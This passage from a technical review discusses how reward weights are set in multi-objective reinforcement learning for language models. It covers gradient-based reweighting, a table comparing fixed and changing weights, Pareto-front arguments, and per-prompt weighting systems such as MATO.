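The second method does change the proportions. It calculates each reward's gradient, the direction in which small parameter changes would raise that reward fastest. It then increases the weights of the rewards whose gradients have the largest dot products with the sum of all the gradients. If the gradients are (2, 0) for correctness, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for brevity, their sum is (3, 1) and their dot products with it are 6, 3 and 1, so correctness gains weight relative to the others. In training, the brevity weight soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to correctness, which took longer to learn.

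With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter model, this method produced much shorter answers than any of three fixed weightings at about the same accuracy. But one of those weightings had done far better in the experiment with the first method, where the learning rate stayed constant instead of decaying. The table gives averages over the best checkpoints of each run.

| Weights | Learning rate | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
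|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | Falling | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | Falling | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | Constant | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The advantage of changing the weights over keeping them fixed almost disappears in the last row, so much of it may come from the training settings. Changing the weights did better on all three measures with another algorithm, REINFORCE, but Lu and colleagues do not report results for weights fixed at the values their method ended with.

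Lu and colleagues also argue that fixed weights cannot reach dents in the Pareto front. But language models choose tokens at random, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the front has no dents when every randomised policy is available. Dents remain possible because a network of limited size may not be able to represent every such policy, but Lu and colleagues don't show that one exists. Even if one does, changing the weights might not reach it, because if the weights settle and training converges, the final model is at least a local optimum for a fixed weighting.

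Their stronger argument is that once a model has mastered an easy reward, training effort should go to the harder ones. This works best when the rewards are compatible. Lu and colleagues found only limited gains on two other models, where shorter answers were less accurate.

### Who chooses the weights?

In most of these systems, a user picks the weights before the reply begins, or a training procedure adjusts them between updates. Even the router that beat LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B learns only which adapters to use for the weights the user picks. The NetHack controller instead learns from a task reward which weights to use, and can change them during the game.

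A few systems choose weights for each prompt or while generating text. Karouzos and Aletras mention Self-Guided Alignment, which infers a user's priorities from the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe RMOD, which treats the choice of weights as a game while a frozen model generates text. *MATO* (2026) starts from the user's target weights and adjusts them based on the text so far. When its developers varied the balance between helpfulness and humour, it offered better trade-offs than other methods that need no training.

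Of these, MATO's changing weights are the most like a controller's, but they are adjusted to achieve a balance the user has already set. A learned controller could instead weight correctness more heavily while a model works through a problem and brevity more heavily while it writes up the answer. A separate task reward would measure whether the answer helped the user.
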